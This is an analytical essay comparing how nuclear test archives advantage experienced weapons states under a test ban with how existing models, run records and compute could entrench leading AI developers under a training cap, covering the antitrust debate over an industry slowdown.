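A single American nuclear test would settle less than its advocates suggest. A successful test of a rebuilt warhead would increase confidence in that warhead, but it would confirm the code only for conditions close to those of past tests. Exploding a radically new design would test the code much harder, but by most accounts the country does not need such a weapon.

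The laboratories could learn more from past tests by calibrating a code on one family of designs, using it to predict tests of quite different designs left out of the calibration, and recording how the error grows as the designs differ more. If the errors stayed small, that would be strong evidence that the code relies on physics rather than fitting. If they grew as quickly as in the worked example with *x* and *y*, the sceptics would be right to doubt the code's predictions for anything new. The 2013 reviewers reported that designers did something like this with the calibrated codes, but nobody has published how different the predicted devices were.

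Holding back a test from the final calibration is a flawed trial, because weapons scientists have known the results of the old tests for decades, and those results have shaped which models they keep and discard. An independent panel could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing the tests and freezing the code before anyone runs it.

Livermore's laser avoids this difficulty because the result of the next shot does not yet exist. If the laboratory published its forecasts beforehand, outsiders could check over several dozen shots whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and whether forecasts get worse when the design changes sharply. These checks would not cover plutonium or the chain reaction. Frankel and colleagues recommend that the United States consider adopting Russia's reading of the test ban treaty, which they say permits very low-yield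 tests. Such tests could show how a chain reaction starts in an aged core, but not whether the first stage would set off the second.

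## Whether long testing records give states an advantage in simulation

If a calibrated code is most reliable near the tests used to calibrate it, a state that tested many kinds of weapon should be able to trust its codes over a wider range of designs than a state that tested few. The National Research Council's 2012 report on the test ban applied this reasoning to every nuclear power. The committee wrote that under a ban, a state can be confident in a weapon only if its design lies within the range of those it has already tested.

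The committee expected Russia and China to be able to modify their weapons within that range without a nuclear test. They would need several tests of more than a kiloton each to develop a new type of strategic weapon outside it, and American sensors and the treaty's monitoring network would probably detect those tests. Russian and Chinese codes are secret, so the committee inferred how those countries' laboratories work, largely from American experience.

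### What tests of different sizes would add

The committee also estimated what a state could learn from tests it tried to hide. The estimate depends on the size of the explosion and how much the state already knows.

| Yield | Chance of hiding it | What an experienced state could do | What a less experienced state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Check warhead safety and resolve some questions about codes and ageing | Gain experience with weapons physics |
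| 1 to 100 tons | Depends strongly on the place | Develop some low-yield weapons | Check warhead safety and work on simple fission designs |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor, unless it muffles the explosion | Check some codes and some untested designs | Improve its fission designs |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very poor | Develop small boosted and two-stage weapons | Begin the same work |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | Develop new kinds of boosted and two-stage weapons | Eventually develop full-scale ones |

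The states with the most experience gain the most from tests at the smallest yields, because they already have designs and codes to check. A state without such designs and codes learns only basic physics and uses up scarce plutonium or enriched uranium.

The committee illustrated this with hydronuclear tests, which release very little nuclear energy (Russia sets the limit at the equivalent of 100 kilograms of TNT). The United States carried out 46 during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to resolve a safety problem, and later lost interest. Soviet scientists carried out about 90 and used some to study how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. The committee therefore thought that such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile. It could not tell how China would use them, since China apparently had no experience with them.

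Public counts of nuclear tests leave these experiments out. President Eisenhower ruled that the American ones were not weapon tests, and a Russian minister classified his country's as laboratory experiments. Russian scientists therefore know more about very small nuclear releases than one would infer from the count of 715 Soviet tests.

A state also has to consider how many tests it needs. If it has a 90 percent chance of hiding each test, its chance of hiding all of them is 81 percent for two tests, 73 percent for three and 35 percent for ten. A single secret test might settle one technical problem with a warhead, but designers have historically needed several to trust a new type.

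### France, Britain and China

France fired its last six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 with the coming ban in mind. According to its 2008 defence white paper, quoted by the National Research Council, France could not guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without testing. It therefore designed the replacements around a "robust warhead" concept that it had validated in the final series.

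"Robust" presumably means that the warhead tolerates small errors, though the quoted passage does not define the word. In the earlier example, the first stage produced 110 units of energy, the second stage needed 100, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty was 2.5. A robust design that produced 130 units with the same uncertainty would have a ratio of 7.5. If the designers had underestimated the uncertainty by a factor of three, the ratio would still be 2.5.

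France used its last tests to make its future warheads depend less on accurate simulation, rather than to collect as much data as possible. This took only six explosions, but French designers chose them after more than 200 others, so the case does not show that six would be enough for a state new to testing. France also paid for a stewardship programme like the American one, with fast computers, an X-ray machine and a large laser.

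Britain and China have each conducted 45 tests on the usual count, but their positions are very different. Britain, which has no test site of its own, fired more than half of its tests with American partners in Nevada, and a 1958 agreement lets the two governments exchange classified information about weapon design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to give Britain a warhead, but Britain's weapons establishment works closely with the American laboratories, and its submarines carry leased American missiles. In 2010 Britain agreed to share an X-ray facility in France, where each country can study its own weapons.

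China had no such partner when it stopped testing. Like France, it used its final tests for a specific purpose. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, writes that China stopped later than the United States and Russia because its designers needed time to perfect a smaller, lighter warhead. Their earlier warheads were too heavy for the road-mobile missile that has since become the backbone of the Chinese force.

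China has since built many more warheads without acknowledging another test. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that outside estimates put the arsenal at around 200 warheads as recently as 2019, while the Pentagon now puts it at close to 600 and expects 1,000 by 2030. Building another 400 copies of a working design takes plutonium, factories and money, but no more test data. The growth of China's arsenal is therefore strong evidence that a short testing record does not prevent a state from building more warheads.

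China's testing record may still limit the kinds of warhead it can add. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. It may also want warheads that are light enough for each missile to carry several, or that fit hypersonic missiles. American designers have more old tests to consult for such work. About half of China's tests were in the atmosphere, where crews could not surround the device with instruments like those American crews lowered into the Nevada shafts.

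### States with few tests or none

India has had a public dispute about whether its tests produced enough data for simulation. On 11 May 1998 it exploded three devices at once, including one it described as a two-stage thermonuclear weapon with a yield of 45 kilotons. Two small explosions followed on 13 May. The government's scientists then announced that the data had strengthened their ability to simulate new designs, and India declared a moratorium on testing.

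In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated preparations at the test site for India's defence research organisation, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had produced much less than the official yield. He wanted India to test again and not to rush into signing the treaty. Foreign seismologists had also estimated the total yield on 11 May at roughly 10 to 20 kilotons, compared with the official figure of nearly 60. R. Chidambaram, who had led the atomic energy department in 1998, defended the official yield with radiochemical measurements and argued that the foreign estimates misjudged the local rock.

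The dispute matters for simulation because this was India's only test of such a device. Suppose Indian designers fitted a code to a yield of 45 kilotons when the true yield was 25. The code would then overestimate the yield of a similar weapon by 80 percent, and India has no second thermonuclear test that could expose the error. American re-analysis changed the official yield of Trinity by 18 percent, far less than the gap between the two Indian accounts. Outsiders cannot settle the matter while the detailed measurements remain secret. A state that has tested a design twenty times can notice that one result looks odd, but a state with only one test has to trust its reading of it.

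India is in a much stronger position with fission weapons. The National Research Council judged that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed a militarily significant capability, at least within their regions, with only a few tests.

North Korea's six tests show how quickly a late starter can advance. The first, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure. Most outside estimates of the sixth, in 2017, lie between 100 and 250 kilotons, and the government called it a hydrogen bomb. Nobody outside the country has confirmed the design, but the yield makes the claim plausible. China exploded a full thermonuclear weapon on its sixth test, in 1967, while the United States needed about thirty tests before its first large thermonuclear explosion in 1952. Later states start out knowing that such weapons can be built, and they have a good deal of published physics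 and faster computers. They can therefore learn more from each test than the United States did from its early ones.

Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test, yet outside analysts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. Historians and journalists have reported that Israeli scientists had access to French test data in the early 1960s, but neither government has confirmed this. If the analysts are right, Israel has kept a nuclear arsenal for half a century with little or no test data of its own. Nobody can say how well its more advanced weapons would work, if it has any. Even so, neighbouring governments do not seem to have dismissed its weapons.

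A state can build the simplest nuclear weapons without testing them. The Hiroshima bomb used a design that nobody had exploded before, and South Africa built six weapons on the same general principle without testing any. The 2012 committee concluded that a country with a modest industrial base and enough fissile material could confidently deploy an unboosted single-stage weapon. It thought obtaining the material was at least as great a barrier as a test ban.

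### The argument that new tests would help China most

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions". But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a television interview in which Trump maintained that Russia and China were testing and that the United States would too.

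Critics of the order replied that other countries would test in turn and China would gain most. American designers have data from more than a thousand explosions and would learn little from one more, whereas Chinese designers have data from only 45 and would learn a great deal. Experts Losey interviewed agreed that renewed American tests would give other states a chance to catch up.

Kulacki reports that at a Chinese weapons institute in 2002, he heard a scientist who had played a key part in China's testing programme argue that the two superpowers had negotiated the test ban to lock in their lead over China. This is one man's view, reported secondhand more than twenty years later, and the scientist had an interest in portraying the treaty as unfair. It does show that the idea of a frozen advantage, which Americans have used to argue against testing, also had a proponent in China's weapons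 programme.

Kulacki is less sure that the frozen advantage is large. He thinks China and the United States may now be able to develop reliable new warheads without explosive testing. If so, a new Chinese test would be useful but not decisive. The 2012 committee, however, thought China would need several large explosions to develop weapons outside the tested range.

China's gain would also depend on the size of the tests. If the United States tested at yields of a few tons and China did the same, the committee's table suggests that both could partly check their codes but neither could develop a new strategic weapon. With tests above 10 kilotons, Chinese designers could explore kinds of weapons that American designers tested decades ago, which would do far more to close the gap.

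### The charge that China tested in 2020

The argument assumes that China has observed its testing moratorium. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, said that China had carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The Hoover Institution points out that the State Department's April 2025 report had identified no new problems with testing moratoria. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes the charge as the most far-reaching American accusation since 1996.

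Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave details eleven days later. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 at China's test site, Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. He added that China had used decoupling, which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock.

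Seismic magnitude gives an explosion's apparent yield, but a muffled explosion could be much larger. In the National Research Council's formula for hard rock in regions that transmit seismic waves well, magnitude equals 4.45 plus the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 therefore corresponds to about 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons. Yeaw later put the unmuffled yield at 10 tons. The committee thought that a cavity in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion that appeared to be 20 tons could have been 400 to 800 tons. The only well-measured American case reduced it by a factor of about 70, in a salt cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had created.

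Independent specialists were not convinced. Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the mix of seismic waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station. He could not rule out a natural event. Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, reported two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO (2026)). The reported coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for signals this weak are likely to be rough. Both events were far below the 500 tons at which the network can identify an explosion, and Floyd said these data alone could not establish their cause.

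Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and found no significant change. They note that the site is large and a test could have taken place elsewhere, or in the same tunnel without leaving a visible trace.

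The public evidence is compatible with a small explosion but does not come close to proving one. American officials may have secret evidence that would change that conclusion, but Yeaw declined to say whether they did. China calls the charge groundless and says Washington wants a pretext for its own tests.

If the charge is true, our inferences about China's view of its archive depend on why the test took place. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may have wanted to check the safety of its warheads, develop smaller ones, or learn how to recognise another country's hidden tests. They also consider an accident like the one in December 1957, when an American safety experiment unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced crews to evacuate part of the Nevada site. Only an attempt to develop smaller warheads would clearly support the view that China lacks data for its codes, and the seismic record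 cannot distinguish between these explanations. By the committee's estimate, a single test in this range would in any case have given China only a partial check of its codes.

The question remained open in late 2026. On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. In mid-November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear states to keep their moratoria, but said it was "too optimistic" to rule out new tests and repeated that Russia would respond in kind (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Four days later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council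 on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the agreement's language modest and non-committal.

### Diminishing returns

The claim that China would gain most rests on diminishing returns, and simple statistics support part of it. Suppose scientists want to estimate one number in a simulation code, and each test measures it with a random error of 10 percent. Averaging *n* tests reduces the random error to 10 ÷ √*n* percent. Suppose also that an equation in the code is wrong, which causes a 2 percent error that averaging does not remove. If the two errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

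| Tests of similar designs | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 45 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 210 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1,030 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

On this model, a state with 1,030 tests has a total error only a fifth smaller than that of a state with 45, despite having about 23 times as many tests. One more test would reduce the error of the state with 45 by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and that of the state with 1,030 by about 1/400 as much. Chinese designers would therefore gain more than American ones from repeating an old kind of test, but neither would gain much.

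The gain from a new test depends on whether it covers conditions that the old ones missed. In the worked example with *x* and *y*, the scientists had tested at *x* = 4, 5 and 6, and their rule was 22 percent too low at *x* = 12. Any number of further tests between 4 and 6 would have left most of that error in place, while a single test at 12 would have exposed it. China has probably left more such gaps than the United States because it carried out fewer tests, and this is a better reason than diminishing returns to think that it would benefit from new tests.

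The American archive is also less varied than its size suggests, since many of its tests examined small changes to related designs or had nothing to do with designing warheads. A state that chose its tests well could collect much of the same information with far fewer explosions. But the American archive is so large that it very likely still covers more kinds of weapon than any other, except perhaps the Russian one.

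The simple model leaves out the codes and instruments that let experienced states extract more from each measurement. An additional test of the right kind might therefore be worth more to them than averaging suggests, and the 2012 committee's view of very small tests is consistent with this. Diminishing returns lower the value of another test to these states while experience raises it, and nobody has published enough to say which effect is stronger for a test of, say, 100 tons.

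### Test data that cross borders

A state can also use tests that it did not conduct. The National Research Council noted that a country could develop more advanced weapons without testing if someone gave it a previously tested design. The Council set aside espionage and transfers when it concluded that states would stay within the range of their own tests, so that conclusion is weaker for a state that can get designs from an ally or by spying.

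The main public case about weapons codes is that of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on them. In 1993, 1994 and 1997, he copied classified files to an unsecured computer system and portable tapes. The FBI's list of the files included source code for programs that simulate weapons, input files describing particular devices, data on the properties of weapon materials, and libraries built on nuclear test results. Together, these files were much of what a foreign laboratory would need to run an American code and compare its results with those of American tests.

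Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999, and he spent nine months in custody. They never charged him with espionage, and nobody proved that he had given the files to China or any other country. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him for the way he had been held. Several of the tapes were never found, and Lee said he had thrown them away. At earlier hearings a senior Los Alamos official had said the files could change the global strategic balance, while John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, thought nearly all the information was already public. The case shows that one person can copy much of an archive.

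In a 1999 report, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information about seven American warheads, including the most advanced, and would use it in its next generation of weapons. The committee also warned that if China obtained American codes and test data, it could combine them with fast computers to reduce its need for further tests.

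An official American damage assessment published a month before the Cox report was more cautious. It also concluded that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons work, but could not separate the contribution of theft from those of open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own research. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who reviewed the Cox report with a group at Stanford, argued that the committee had not supported many of its claims about theft and had overstated the harm. China had also carried out its last test only three years before the report, and its latest warhead designs probably drew partly on its own final test series. The evidence that some information leaked is much stronger than the evidence that the leak replaced a testing programme.

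The worked example gives some idea of how useful stolen data would be to a state with a short test record. Suppose a rival has done a single test, at *x* = 9, where the true value is 26.1. Its calibrated rule is *y* = 2.9*x*, which is 9 percent too low at *x* = 12. If it steals only the other state's rule, *y* = 2.5*x*, it gains nothing, because that rule is worse at 12 than its own. If it steals the original measurements at 4, 5 and 6, it can see that *y* ÷ *x* rises steadily from 2.4 at 4 to 2.6 at 6 and then to 2.9 at 9, in its own test. That pattern suggests the true law, which predicts the value at 12 exactly.

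The stolen measurements are valuable here because they cover conditions that the thief had not tested. A stolen code could mislead, since its original developers fitted its adjustments to their own designs. A thief might also not know which numbers represented physics and which were corrections, and would have nobody to ask. Britain's scientists work with the Americans who made the adjustments and can ask them. An alliance therefore passes on much more of an archive's value than a theft does, though an ally can withdraw its help.

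### Which tasks depend on a long record

The country cases make it possible to separate the tasks for which a long record matters from those for which it hardly does.

| Task | How much a longer record helps | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build a simple fission weapon | Not at all | South Africa built six without testing |
| Build more copies of a proven warhead | Very little | China's growth from about 200 warheads to about 600 |
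| Keep proven warheads working | Little beyond the tests relevant to each type | France and Britain have kept theirs without testing since the 1990s |
| Adapt old designs to new uses | Considerably, if the tests were varied | Russia could field new low-yield weapons based on past designs |
| Deploy a new type outside the tested range | Not enough to avoid new tests | The 2012 committee's finding on Russia and China |

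The evidence that old warheads can be kept working is weaker than the table may suggest. The French and British governments trust their weapons, but neither country, nor the United States, is publicly known to have exploded a maintained warhead since it stopped testing.

A long testing record helps a state most clearly in adapting old designs, because its archive is more likely to contain one close to what it now wants. The National Research Council thought it highly likely that the United States could match new Russian low-yield weapons using its existing test experience. China, with 45 tests, may have no similar design to adapt, although its secret archive could hold more than outsiders know.

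The number of tests therefore gives only a rough idea of who is ahead. Russia and the United States almost certainly have an advantage over China in this kind of work, but Russia's smaller total of 715 tests does not obviously make it weaker than the United States. Britain and China have each run 45 tests, but Britain's are more useful as long as its alliance with the United States lasts. India's only thermonuclear test is disputed, so India may be less certain of its most powerful weapon than North Korea is after six tests, although both countries' neighbours take their deterrents seriously.

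## The case that AI developers hold a similar advantage

A state that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps its measurements, its designs and, for a while, its experienced staff. A company that stopped training AI models would keep the equivalents. It would also keep finished models that can help develop the next ones, an advantage no weapons laboratory has. The strongest case that a training limit would favour frontier developers rests on what they could still do with their existing models.

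Developers train a large model by running a calculation, often for weeks or months, that adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts its training data well. They then give the model tasks and reward success, a stage called reinforcement learning. A training limit would typically cap the amount of calculation, which developers call compute.

The parallel with test archives is an inference. Critics of an AI slowdown argue that it would protect the leading companies, but they base this on market power. The nuclear comparisons in the debate are about arms treaties and chain reactions. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites a missile treaty as a precedent for checking that rivals have really stopped. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) mentions observers who liken a US-China pact to a non-proliferation agreement.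 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway chain reaction.

### What developers hold

| What a developer holds | How the developer uses it | Nearest use of a test archive |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past training runs | Forecast how a larger run will turn out, and find the cause when one fails | Calibrating a code and finding out why it missed a result |
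| Earlier models | Write training examples, grade answers and do research | Running a calibrated code in place of a test |
| Records of how people use its products | Find the tasks on which its models fail | Widening the tested range with varied tests |
| Safety evaluations and incident reports | Judge whether a new model is safe to release | Investigating defects and supporting the yearly assessments |

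Records of past runs matter because a developer can afford very few runs at the largest size. It trains smaller models first, plots their errors against compute, and extends the curve. Suppose runs of 1, 10 and 100 units of compute gave error scores of 50, 40 and 32. Each tenfold increase cut the error by a fifth, so the developer expects a score of 25.6 from a run of 1,000 units. A newcomer that has done only the runs of 1 and 10 units has to extend the curve much further. If it measures the score of its larger run 5 percent too high, as 42 instead of 40, its forecast for 1,000 units is 29.6, about 16 percent too high. If the experienced developer makes the same 5 percent mistake on its run of 100 units, and extends the line from its smallest run through its largest, its forecast is only about 8 percent too high. Weapons designers are in the same position when they extrapolate from calibrated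 codes.

The records also cover failures. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In one case a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. A company that has never run jobs on that scale has not met faults of this kind, and a small experiment may not produce them.

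An AI developer's earlier models can help train new ones. A language model can write practice problems with worked answers for another model to train on, score that model's attempts far faster than people could, and write the software for the next training run. A test archive has no exact counterpart to this. The closest is a weapons code, which only calculates what its developers have programmed.

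A developer can learn from user records how its models do on tasks that its own staff would not have thought to set. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its programming tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It designed the analysis to preserve privacy and to study how people work, so the analysis is evidence of the record's size, not of its use in training. Whether a developer may train on such records depends on the terms its users have accepted.

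Incident records let a developer check its safeguards as weapons scientists check a simulation code against an old test. Anthropic had an automated Claude reviewer examine the software changes that had caused past failures of its public service. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those failures. A company with no history of failures could not have run this check.

Such records could matter more under a limit than without one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Companies that have already investigated many failures would probably meet those thresholds sooner.

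### What existing models do for their owners

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their models contribute to their own research. Outsiders can't check most of these figures.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

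The company also reports experiments in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. On average, the models reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with the human is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

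In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents (copies of the model that work on their own for long periods) work on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

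Claude's judgement about what to research is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions in both cases.

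In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Staff still supervise that work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to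 eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

These companies are preparing to go public, which gives them a reason to make their models look impressive. They have also used the figures as a warning. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time. OpenAI itself expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because work that agents cannot do will become the bottleneck. Even if the figures were heavily discounted, existing models would still be doing a good deal of the work that leads to new ones.

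A newcomer can rent some of this help. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices it charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A rival with 100 researchers would pay about $15 million a year to match that, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the model. The seller also decides what to sell and when. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output show a stage of "internal access" to Mythos Preview before the model's release. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to high-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. It later said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Such decisions may have good safety reasons, but they also prevent a newcomer from buying everything a frontier developer has.

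### A cap on new training runs

Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than 100 units of compute. The leading developer finished a run of 1,000 units before the cap began. A newcomer had only finished a run of 100 units and was raising money for a larger one.

| Activity | Leader | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to a model | Continues, with the 1,000-unit model | Continues, with the 100-unit model |
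| Generate data and grade answers for runs under the cap | Uses the 1,000-unit model | Uses its own weaker model, or rents a better one if the seller allows it |
| Write code and run small experiments | Uses the 1,000-unit model | The same choice |
| Plan a large run for when the cap ends | Has records up to 1,000 units | Has records up to 100 units |
| Train a new 1,000-unit model | Forbidden | Forbidden |

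The cap bars both companies from larger training runs, but the leader has already done one. The newcomer can still catch up by finding methods that use compute more efficiently. To match the leader's model with a run of 100 units, it needs methods ten times as efficient. If its methods double in efficiency every year, that takes about 3.3 years.

The leader is also looking for better methods, with help from its model. If its efficiency triples every year, its capped runs will match its old model after 2.1 years and surpass it from then on. When the newcomer reaches the equivalent of 1,000 units, the leader will be at about 3,800. Without the cap, a newcomer with enough money could have tried a 1,000-unit run immediately.

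The gap widens only because I assume the newcomer progresses more slowly than the leader. If both companies' methods tripled in efficiency each year, perhaps because the newcomer rented the leader's model, the newcomer and the leader's own capped runs would both match the old model after 2.1 years. The result therefore depends on how quickly rivals can catch up by other routes.

A cap on the largest runs would also free compute for other work. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 gave a small example of this. In the following week, its reinforcement learning compute fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for its other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A broader restriction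 on 20 July had much more effect. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models, and its reinforcement learning compute dropped sharply.

The leader's income would probably continue as well. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the most advanced models. She argued that developers could earn more by selling what they already have, while saving the billions of dollars that each new model costs to train. Anthropic expects the world to change greatly even if model capabilities stayed at their June 2026 level. In the first weeks of one project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, so many that fixing them became slower than finding them.

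### Training before the cap begins

If a model trained before the cap takes effect keeps its value while the cap lasts, developers have a reason to finish one before then, much as France carried out its last nuclear tests with the coming test ban in mind.

Suppose that the company with the best model earns $10 billion a year at its closest rival's expense, and that a rival normally catches up in six months. The lead is worth $5 billion, so if rushing out a larger model costs an extra $8 billion, no company would do it. Suppose governments then announce a two-year cap. A rival that misses the deadline has to wait two years and then spend six months catching up, so the lead is worth $25 billion and rushing out the larger model would be profitable.

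The rival can make the same calculation. If only one company rushes, it gains $17 billion after costs and the other loses $25 billion. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each loses the $8 billion it spent. Each company is better off rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the developers' position on slowing down.

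The same incentive would persist after the cap began. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Governments could weaken the incentive to rush by imposing the cap without notice, but that would be hard if several countries had to negotiate it first.

### Who argues that limits protect the leaders

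This argument became prominent after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. A version of the argument had already appeared in June, when Amodei proposed mandatory testing and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

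Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, is the most senior competition official to make the argument. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner appointed by President Biden, told NPR that smaller companies shut out by a freeze would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

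Rivals of the leading developers also say that a freeze or slowdown would favour the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that under an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Both men have a commercial interest in criticising their competitors, but they also know better than most what their own organisations lack.

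Other critics focus on who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. But motive is a poor test of the argument, because a limit could entrench Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere, and a self-interested proposal could still prevent a disaster.

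Antitrust law could stop some private agreements. Felstead says that courts generally treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its reasons, and that a formal agreement to pause might count as one. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties, would also help prove an illegal agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents the legal risk as an obstacle to useful cooperation, since developers that worked together on safety could avoid a race to the bottom. Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

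If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, Felstead says, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The entrenchment problem would remain, because in the worked example of a cap, the leader keeps its 1,000-unit model whether the limit comes from a statute or a private deal.

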